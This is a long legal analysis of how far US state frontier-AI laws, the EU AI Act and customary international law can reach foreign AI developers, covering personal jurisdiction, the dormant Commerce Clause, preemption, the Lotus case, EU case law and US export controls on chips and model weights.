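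The Court found it sufficient that the law covered conduct "closely related to the United States" with important foreign policy implications, Howe (2025) reports in *Court allows lawsuits by U.S. victims of overseas terrorist attacks*. It did not say how far Congress can go. Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) stresses that the decision concerns cases in which a federal statute authorises jurisdiction, so a federal AI law would need a clause authorising it.

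A federal AI law could, for example, authorise lawsuits against any developer that supplies a frontier model to users anywhere in the United States. A company with ten customers in each of the fifty states could not then avoid a lawsuit by arguing that it had too few in any one state. Congress could probably also cover a foreign developer whose agents attack American computer networks, since those attacks closely concern the United States and its foreign policy. A law covering a Hangzhou laboratory merely because it trained a large enough model would raise the question that *Fuld* left open.

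Congress would also have to choose the court carefully. If it let state attorneys general enforce the federal law in federal court, they could benefit from *Fuld*. If it sent them to state courts, the Fourteenth Amendment's minimum contacts test would presumably still apply. An appeals court has held that even the local courts of the District of Columbia, which Congress created, remain bound by that test, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*.

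## Constitutional limits on a US state's reach

Even if a court has power over a foreign developer, the developer can argue that the state had no authority to pass the law. The US Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that the states' power to regulate such commerce is limited even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. At its core, the doctrine bans protectionism, so a state may almost never favour its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. Companies that object to state AI laws mostly argue instead that the state controls business outside its borders, or burdens national trade for too little local benefit.

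### Laws with effects in other states

In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The law required a bidder to register its offer with Illinois if the target company had certain links to the state, even if none of the company's shareholders lived there. Four justices reasoned that a state may not directly regulate sales that take place wholly outside it.

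The Supreme Court went further in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices to Connecticut wholesalers were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states, so a brewer that had posted a Connecticut price could not freely cut its price in Massachusetts. The Court struck down this law too, saying that a state may not pass a law whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond its borders, and that judges should consider what would happen if other states passed similar laws.

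In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of *Healy* that would threaten any state law that a national company finds easiest to follow everywhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. Producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce outside the state, and all nine justices refused. In their view, *Healy* and similar cases concerned price laws that favoured the state's own people over outsiders.

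Scholars disagree about how much of the older extraterritoriality doctrine survives. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, says it is dead, while Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argues that it persists. The American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, stresses in a memo that California's pork law neither controlled prices nor required sellers to affirm them. Laws that do either remain vulnerable. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled what manufacturers charged in sales outside the state. Frontier AI laws do not set prices, so this part of the doctrine gives developers little help against them.

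*Edgar* is more useful to them. The Court did not overrule it in *Ross*, and described it in a footnote as a case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit applied a similar idea to a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when a Californian resold their work. It refused to let the law apply to sales outside California, even though the seller lived in the state. Applying SB 53 to a Hangzhou laboratory that has never dealt with a Californian would go further, because neither the conduct nor the company would have any link to California.

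### Weighing burdens against benefits

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law that treats everyone alike, but only if the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona melons in the state instead of at its existing plant in California, 31 miles away. A new plant would have cost about $200,000, and Arizona mainly wanted the fruit to carry the state's name. The Supreme Court sided with the company.

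The justices split over the *Pike* test in *Ross*. As Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* explains, Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that courts could not do the weighing the producers wanted, which would have meant comparing the cost of rebuilding a farm with a voter's moral objection to cruelty. The other six preserved the test, and four of them would have let the producers try to prove their case. A developer can therefore challenge an AI law under *Pike*, but it first has to show a substantial burden on interstate trade and not merely on its own budget.

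### The arguments over SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Frazier, a law scholar, argued against extraterritorial state AI laws before the House Judiciary Committee, on the ground that states are equals. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's training rules also shape the model that people in Texas use, though Texans have no vote in California. If New York then sets different rules, the developer must satisfy both states or follow the stricter rules everywhere, regardless of where it trains the model. The Civitas Institute adds that courts have used the inevitability of some out-of-state effects as an excuse for weak enforcement.

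Opponents of state AI laws also try to distinguish *Ross*. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI development involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* contends that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits. a16z has a financial interest in the answer because it invests in AI companies.

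The pork producers made nearly the same argument and lost. They said that meat from a single pig goes to buyers in many states, so farms could not easily raise separate animals for California. A developer may even find it easier than a farmer to stop selling in California, since it can refuse accounts with billing addresses there.

Defenders of the state laws first argue that they are even-handed. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue apply equally to companies in San Francisco and London, and California's law burdens Californian companies most. The laws also mainly require disclosure. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, written before the governor signed the RAISE Act, describes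 the act as an attempt to regulate training. That description fits the final version poorly, because developers write their own safety frameworks and choose how to train.

That defence has two weak points. The first is that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a state can penalise it for skipping a promised test during a training run in London. The developer can reply that it never agreed to let California regulate its laboratory, but it made the promise itself, and the state has an obvious interest in whether promises about a product sold there are true.

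New York's exemption for academic research is a more serious problem, because only institutions in the state qualify. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents, applying the ban on discrimination to non-profit bodies. A university in Boston that trained a frontier model could use that decision against New York. Even if the university won, the court could extend the exemption or remove it and leave the rest of the act in force.

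The burden of complying also looks modest under *Pike*. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. The three states' frontier laws have no apparent conflict like the one in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), where the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks because Arkansas required straight ones. Illinois's yearly audit is probably the requirement most vulnerable to a *Pike* claim, because it is a heavier burden than anything in the other two laws and SB 315 puts no territorial limit on it.

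Disclosure laws may be more exposed to a First Amendment objection, which does not depend on where the developer trained its model. Companies can argue that a duty to publish opinions about risk unconstitutionally compels speech.

### What New York's territorial clause changes

MultiState's suggestion that New York's territorial wording could help its act survive is right for some developers and makes little difference to others.

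| Developer | Commerce Clause claim against SB 53 | Commerce Clause claim against the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou laboratory with no American activity | Strong, if a court reads the act as covering it | Unnecessary, because the act does not cover it |
| London company selling API access in the state | Weak | Weak |
| Hangzhou laboratory whose weights a stranger runs in the state | Fairly strong | Fairly strong on the wide reading of "operating" |

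The clause removes the *Edgar* problem in the first row. It changes nothing in the second row, because the London company would still write one framework for a model it sells worldwide, and *Ross* already weakens that objection. The clause may hurt the state in the third row, because a court that reads "operating" literally would make the laboratory's duties depend on someone else's choice.

California courts can reach much the same result by applying the state's presumption against extraterritoriality and by preferring readings that keep a statute constitutional. But a foreign developer has to predict how a California court will rule, whereas New York's limit is written into the act.

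### Foreign trade

A state law that affects trade with other countries faces stricter limits. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county had taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers that passed through its ports, although Japan already taxed them in full. The Supreme Court struck down the tax after asking two questions that do not arise in purely domestic cases: whether the tax created a substantial risk of double taxation between countries, and whether it stopped the United States from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade.

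The Court was more lenient in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California calculated a multinational company's tax from a share of its worldwide income, a method foreign governments had protested for years. A British bank argued that the method exposed it to double taxation and forced it to keep expensive records. The Court upheld the tax. Congress had known about the method and declined to ban it, and executive branch statements without the force of law could not make the tax unconstitutional.

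Both cases concerned taxes, so courts would have to adapt their tests to AI safety rules. The Singapore company could complain that it must now report to California as well as to the European Commission. That complaint is weak on its own, because a second report adds work but does not conflict with the first. The Hangzhou laboratory would have a better case if Chinese law forbade it to publish what SB 53 requires. In *Barclays*, California's rules eased the burden by accepting reasonable approximations, but SB 53 has no exception for foreign secrecy laws. If the laws did conflict, a court could refuse to apply the publication duty to that laboratory without striking down the act.

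The "one voice" argument faces the same obstacle as in *Barclays*. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws and has so far declined.

### Foreign policy

Federal foreign policy can also displace a state law under foreign-affairs preemption. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Supreme Court held that the state law was an obstacle to the federal sanctions because its restrictions applied whatever the president decided.

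*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to SB 53, because it concerned a California disclosure law that reached abroad. The law required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The president had meanwhile agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a fund and an international commission. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

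A developer could point out that SB 53, like California's insurance law, demands information about a company's conduct abroad. But the insurance law dealt with one diplomatic dispute that the president had already settled by agreement, while SB 53 applies to every developer above a threshold. The developer's argument would become much stronger if the United States promised another country to keep reports of AI incidents confidential, since a state duty to publish the same facts could then undermine that promise.

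A general statement that American AI companies must stay ahead is a weaker basis. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) notes that President Trump's order against state AI laws cites national security and global competition. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not bind state courts with a memorandum, even one meant to carry out an international judgment. Trump's order is addressed to federal officials, so the argument that it binds California is even weaker.

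### The executive order and the lawsuits

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and put states with "onerous" ones at risk of losing some federal broadband money. The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, its grounds for suing include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that creating the task force does not displace any state law. Developers have to comply with state laws until a court or Congress acts.

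Other agencies have moved slowly. The Commerce Department had to list onerous state laws, including those that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the First Amendment. SB 53 could fit that description. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained in June that the list was late and that the delay was holding up a possible federal disclosure standard.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission cannot preempt state law. The commission's theory would fit the frontier laws badly anyway, because on this point the order addressed laws that make developers alter truthful output, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act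 do not require.

No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have begun by early December 2026. The nearest case is a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed on 9 April 2026 against Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the act covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built or ran it, and that the act failed the *Pike* test. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later but relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

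The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the task force's first victory, but no court ruled on the Commerce Clause claims, because Colorado replaced the act in May. The case therefore gives little guidance on frontier laws, although it suggests a lawsuit can help persuade a legislature to back down. xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on tools that create nude images of people without consent. The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reports that xAI relies on the First Amendment in that case and that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August.

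The administration has had more success against a frontier AI bill that had not yet become law. In February the White House told a Utah senator it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which used the same 10^26 threshold. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The next test may come when New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

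### Bills in Congress

Congress can override state AI laws by statute but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

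They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" leaves room for dispute over whether duties already in force would survive.

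On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

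If a federal AI law set only minimum requirements, a foreign developer might have to follow both that law and a stricter state law. The developer could probably still challenge the state law under the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress may authorise state laws that the clause would otherwise forbid, but the Supreme Court requires it to do so in unmistakably clear terms, and a provision that only saves stricter state laws from preemption may not be enough.

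The bill as introduced would also leave generally applicable state law in place, so a state could still pursue a developer without using its frontier statute. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

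Neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a law that preempts stronger state rules less likely, though Trump can still veto a law that protects those rules.

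## International law limits on reaching foreign conduct

The dormant Commerce Clause limits California but not Congress, the EU or South Korea. All four must respect customary international law when they regulate foreign developers. Its rules arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law treats the United States as one state, so if California used SB 53 to claim authority over a Hangzhou laboratory, China would complain to Washington. For the same reason, a laboratory that sold its model only in Texas would have a link to the United States under customary law, even though it had none to California.

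### The *Lotus* judgment and its two readings

Late on 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France and Turkey agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

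France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but that it has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its own laws to people and acts abroad.

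On the permissive reading of *Lotus*, a state may regulate foreign conduct unless a specific rule forbids it. *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）* (和仁, 2026) calls this the principle of residual sovereignty, because a state stays free to act where no rule applies. On this reading, California could regulate a training run in Hangzhou unless China proved that a rule prohibited it.

On the restrictive reading, a state needs a recognised link to whatever it regulates. Judge Loder took this position in his dissent, arguing that a state's criminal law cannot cover a foreigner's offence on foreign territory without infringing the other state's sovereignty. The majority's reasoning also gives this reading some support, because the majority treated the *Boz-Kourt* as equivalent to Turkish territory and noted that the offence had taken effect there, which gave Turkey a territorial link.

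The restrictive reading is closer to how governments behave today, since they usually defend laws on foreign conduct by naming a link to their own country. ASCL's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) observes that such laws are now pervasive in fields like competition and data privacy, but that their place in international law remains disputed. States can settle the matter by treaty, as they did for ship collisions in a 1958 convention that allows only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute. No such treaty exists for AI developers.

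### The accepted links

| Link | What a state may regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, property and conduct within its borders | New York regulates a model running on servers in Manhattan |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home | South Korea regulates a chatbot run from Singapore that many Koreans use |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they are | Singapore regulates a Singapore company's training run in Malaysia |
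| Protection of the state | Foreign conduct against its security or a few other vital interests | China punishes a foreigner for hacking its military from abroad |
| Universality | A few crimes that all states want to suppress, such as piracy and genocide | None so far for frontier AI |

Some states also claim jurisdiction because the victim was their national. The *Lotus* court did not decide whether international law allows this, and states now accept it mainly for terrorism and other serious crimes.

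The fourth Restatement's "genuine connection" test underlies all these links. Ryngaert points out that the test leaves room for new links if enough states adopt them and accept them as law. A state could argue that training a model with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous enough to justify a new link. The wording of SB 53 and parts of Illinois's SB 315 is broad enough to cover foreign developers on that basis, but two U.S. state laws that no court has applied in this way are weak evidence of a worldwide practice.

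A state would most likely try to stretch the effects doctrine, an existing jurisdictional link. The American Law Institute's third Restatement covered foreign conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in the territory. The fourth edition's rule, which the online casebook H2O reproduces, mentions only conduct that has such an effect. A model that has never left its developer's servers in Hangzhou has had no effect in California. The older wording would help the state only if the developer intended a substantial effect there.

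### Whether a state must weigh foreign interests

Two states can each have a valid link to the same developer. If the Hangzhou laboratory sells its model in California, China can regulate it as a Chinese company and the United States can regulate the sales. Does international law require one state to give way when the other has the stronger interest?

The Third Restatement presented reasonableness as a requirement of international law. Even a state with a recognised link could not regulate if doing so would be unreasonable. The Fourth Restatement concludes that state practice does not support this case-by-case balancing, and instead treats reasonableness as a principle that US courts may use to read limits into federal statutes.

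The fourth edition is more persuasive on customary law. Ryngaert, who would like a stronger limit, found only two decisions that supported a customary rule: a German merger case from 1982 and the US Supreme Court's *Empagran* judgment of 2004. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the EU's Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests against EU competition law. Ryngaert argues that restraint can still follow from general principles of law, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing rights, which do not require uniform state practice. A developer could make that argument but would be unwise to rely on it.

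A rule of international law would weigh the interests of both countries, but under the American principle a court can find a law reasonable because it serves a legitimate US interest, even if the other country's interest is greater. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the Supreme Court applied US antitrust law to London reinsurers that Britain already regulated, because it saw no conflict between the two countries' laws. A London developer would probably also fail if it objected to a federal AI law merely because British officials already supervised it. If a federal statute clearly contradicts international law, US courts apply the statute.

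### Local acts that trigger duties about conduct abroad

Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) distinguishes two ways a law can reach foreign conduct. An extraterritorial law imposes duties on someone who has no relevant connection with the territory. Territorial extension requires such a connection, for example a sale, but makes compliance depend partly on conduct abroad.

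The EU AI Act's copyright duty is territorial extension, even on the broad reading in recital 106, because it applies only to providers that place a model on the Union market. A law requiring every laboratory in the world to respect European copyright reservations would be extraterritorial. Scott finds that the EU generally uses territorial extension to push other countries to act on shared problems, not simply to export its own rules. She also notes that the EU has criticised the United States for using both territorial extension and extraterritorial legislation.

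The leading case is *Air Transport Association of America*, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) considered the EU's emissions trading scheme for airlines. From 2012, any airline that flew into or out of an EU airport had to surrender permits for emissions from the whole flight, even though most of a flight from San Francisco to Paris, for example, is outside European airspace. US airlines objected that the EU was regulating flights over other countries and the high seas.

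The court rejected this argument because a plane at a European airport is physically in the EU and therefore under its full jurisdiction, and the airline has chosen to fly there. The scheme did not cover planes that merely crossed European airspace. The court added that the EU may in principle require operators to meet its environmental standards as a condition of commercial activity on its territory, even if the pollution partly originates elsewhere.

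A developer that sells a model in France has chosen to enter the market, much as an airline does when it flies there. But unlike a plane, which lands in the country, the model can stay on a server in Singapore while customers reach it through an API. Training may also end months before the first sale, whereas a flight is one continuous activity. The EU's restriction on cosmetics tested on animals is a closer comparison on timing, because the tests also come before the sale.

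The court also relied on the EU's climate treaties, and no equivalent treaty on the safety of frontier models supports the AI Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals in general terms with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the court did not require a treaty, saying only that the EU's power to set conditions applies in particular where a treaty supports the objective.

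The judgment also shows how hard it would be to overturn the AI Act on this ground. The court confirmed that customary international law binds the EU and that a company can rely on it to challenge the EU's authority to legislate. But judges will intervene only if the EU institutions made a "manifest" error in applying it. A foreign provider could raise the argument when appealing a fine, but it would have to show such an error.

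### Effects and worldwide duties in the EU court

*Air Transport Association* concerned conduct with a physical link to Europe. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered deals between Intel, an American chipmaker, and Lenovo, a Chinese computer company, for processors delivered in China. The European Commission claimed that the deals were part of a plan to keep computers with a rival's chips off the market, including in Europe.

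In the Intel case, the EU's highest court held that EU competition law covers foreign conduct if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. According to Competition Bulletin (2017), this was the first time the court had accepted this test, although a lower EU court had done so in 1999. Probable effects are enough. The court also looked at Intel's strategy as a whole, because otherwise a company could split a worldwide plan into deals that each seemed too small to matter in Europe. It sent the case back on other grounds but rejected all of Intel's objections to jurisdiction.

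One of Intel's objections was that the link to Europe is too weak when a company first sells components outside Europe to an unrelated buyer. The Singapore developer could argue the same if it supplies a Korean firm that later sells a product in Spain. The *Intel* judgment would help the Commission if the developer had planned to reach Europe through a series of such customers, but much less if it made one sale in Seoul and knew nothing about the later sale in Spain.

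*Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertes* (2019), known as *Google v. CNIL*, concerned how far a duty extends once EU law applies. People can ask Google to remove certain links from search results for their name. In 2015 the French data protection authority told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from the European versions and later offered to block them for users in the person's home country. The authority fined Google €100,000.

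In *Google v CNIL*, Google argued that a duty to remove search results worldwide would interfere with other countries. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not currently require worldwide removal. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* explains that countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently, as the court recognised, and that the court did not think the legislation's wording clearly established a worldwide right. But EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either, and IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) quotes the passage that lets national authorities order it where appropriate.

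Google v CNIL strengthens model providers' argument that recital 106 of the EU AI Act cannot extend the Act's copyright duty to copying in Singapore, because the court looked for clear wording before extending a duty beyond the EU. The Commission would answer that Google's duty concerned search results shown to people outside the EU, while Article 53 of the Act concerns models sold inside it.

The blog finds the EU court "surprisingly permissive" overall. In *Air Transport Association* and *Intel*, the judges used international law to justify the reach of EU law rather than restrict it. European governments had once protested that American antitrust law broke international law by relying on the effects of foreign conduct.

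### Four claims in order of support

The table applies these rules to four ways of covering a foreign developer or its suppliers, starting with the best supported.

| Claim | Best available link | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A sale in the territory triggers the duty | Territory | Strong |
| Use of a system's output in the territory triggers it | Territory or effects | Good if the use is foreseeable, weak if it is accidental |
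| US technology in a foreign-made item brings the item under US control | Protection of the state | Disputed |
| Training alone triggers the duty, with no local link | None clearly recognised | Very weak |

*Air Transport Association* supports duties that depend on a sale, and the developer can avoid those duties by staying out of the market. The case gives weaker support if another firm made the sale without the developer's knowledge, because the developer did not choose to enter the market.

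**Use of output.** When a Berlin lender relies on a foreign credit score, the use happens in Germany and affects people there. The company that sold the lender the score should have expected this. But if a Toronto consultancy's client forwards a report to Berlin without warning, the consultancy has not chosen to do business in Europe, and one report may have no substantial effect there.

This gives the consultancy another argument for reading the AI Act's output clause as covering only foreseeable use. In *Air Transport Association*, the court said it must interpret EU legislation in light of international law. Under *Intel*, foreseeability is part of the effects test, so a court could read the same condition into the Act without striking down any of its provisions.

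The US claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made chips has less support, because goods do not take on the nationality of the technology used to make them. The European Community argued this in 1982, after the Reagan administration banned foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. That September, a Dutch court ordered a Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the ban. The United States lifted the ban in November.

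The United States has a better security argument now than it did then, because advanced chips can help a rival develop weapons. But the protective link traditionally covers direct threats such as espionage and counterfeiting a state's currency, and it would have few limits if it covered every item that might strengthen a rival. The technological link resembles Ryngaert's example of a dollar payment that only passes through an American bank, because in both cases the people and the transaction may otherwise be entirely foreign.

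A US state would struggle to justify regulating a Hangzhou laboratory that trains a large model and uses it only in China. The effects test accepts probable effects, but the general possibility that the model might one day help someone attack an American city is neither immediate nor clearly foreseeable. The security argument is also weak if the laboratory has done nothing against the United States. On the permissive reading of *Lotus*, California could still pass a law covering the laboratory unless China proved that international law prohibited it. But Californian officials could not inspect the laboratory without China's consent.

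The best objection to this ranking is that it gives too much weight to what triggers a duty and too little to what the duty requires. Ryngaert's *Whither Territoriality* (2014) argues that the EU relies only nominally on territory when it sets conditions for access to its market. Because of a few sales in France, the copyright duty could oblige a developer to change how it gathers data in Singapore for a model it sells worldwide. A duty to check a credit score for bias before a Berlin lender uses it may affect foreign conduct much less and protect people in Germany more directly. A ranking by local interest would put the credit-score duty above the copyright duty.

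This objection has force, especially for a market so large that few developers could leave it. But the ranking is still a better guide to what courts will do. The EU court gave great weight to the airlines' choice to fly to Europe, and a sale gives the developer notice of the law and a way to avoid it. A court that took proportionality seriously could accept the trigger and narrow the duty in the worst cases.

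### What an objecting state can do

A government that thinks another state has exceeded its authority can protest, and this has legal value because a practice is less likely to become customary law if other states oppose it. The *Lotus* court noted that it knew of no government that had protested against laws treating an offence as committed where its effects occurred. But the protesting government has to deny the other state's authority, and not only complain that the law is expensive or unfair.

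A government can also pass a blocking statute, which forbids its companies to obey a foreign law. The EU's 1996 statute bars European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets them claim compensation for losses the sanctions cause. China adopted similar rules in 2021. If China used them against SB 53, a Hangzhou laboratory with Californian customers could face penalties in California for withholding a safety framework and in China for publishing one. A foreign court need not accept a blocking statute as an excuse for breaking the foreign law.

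These measures can work even after a legal defeat. US airlines lost their challenge to the EU's emissions scheme in the Court of Justice, but in 2012 Congress let the transport secretary forbid them to take part in it. China and India also took steps to stop their airlines from complying. The EU then suspended the scheme for most flights to and from countries outside Europe.

Trade measures put pressure on the whole economy instead of the regulated company. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that US lawmakers asked President Trump in July 2026 to open such an investigation into two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms as gatekeepers, and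 the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other online risks.

The Trump administration had already made broader threats. In February 2025 the president ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In December the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies and threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", according to TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026*. It named European companies that benefit from access to the US market, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify. The United States also restricted travel by Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The European Commission replied that it applied its digital rules fairly and without discrimination.

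The dispute continued in 2026. After the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's original tariffs, Washington opened new investigations into unfair trade practices that could justify replacement tariffs, the Greek news site Newsbeast reports. On 19 October, the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted their American rivals (Evans, 2026, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of 'Devastating' Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*). In a separate dispute over how far EU sustainability rules cover American companies, a Commission spokesperson said the EU's regulatory autonomy was not negotiable, according to the Greek news site Dnews.

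Few of these threats were about the AI Act. Puzder urged Europe to drop its "regulatory mindset" on AI and quantum computing, but his specific complaints were about the Digital Markets Act and the treatment of American companies. The administration addressed the AI Act more directly in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The mission was objecting to how the Commission planned to apply the Act. The EU published the code that July.

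Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Nagrath (2026) objects in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU. She argues that the costs fall disproportionately on American companies and could weaken the United States in its competition with China. These arguments concern trade and competitiveness and do not show that the EU lacks authority over models that companies sell there.

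The US government would find it awkward to deny that authority, since its own controls on foreign-made chips rest on a weaker jurisdictional link. Its complaints therefore give American developers no legal defence to the AI Act. Developers may still benefit if the threat of tariffs makes the Commission slower to impose fines or more willing to soften the rules.

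## US export controls on model weights, model access and training chips

AI statutes regulate people and companies that carry out certain activities, such as training a model or selling it in France, while US export controls regulate items. The restrictions on an item usually stay with it when it changes hands. A data centre in Malaysia needs a US licence to sell its used Nvidia chips to a company in Shanghai, even if neither company is American and the chips have never been in the United States.

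The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. The Act provides for fines and prison sentences. BIS can also put pressure on a foreign company with no US operations or assets by adding it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers anywhere in the world then need a licence to supply that company with items subject to the EAR.

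### Exports, reexports and transfers

The regulations restrict four kinds of act.

| Act | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | A San Francisco developer copies its weights to a server in Dublin |
| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | A Malaysian data centre ships its chips to Shanghai |
| Transfer (in-country) | Changing an item's user or use within one foreign country | A Malaysian data centre hands its chips to another Malaysian company |
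| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | A San Francisco developer gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export counts as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose.

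These acts need a licence only if the item is "subject to the EAR". This category includes everything in the United States, regardless of who owns it, American items abroad, and foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content. The regulations generally don't cover technology and software that their owner has published for anyone to obtain.

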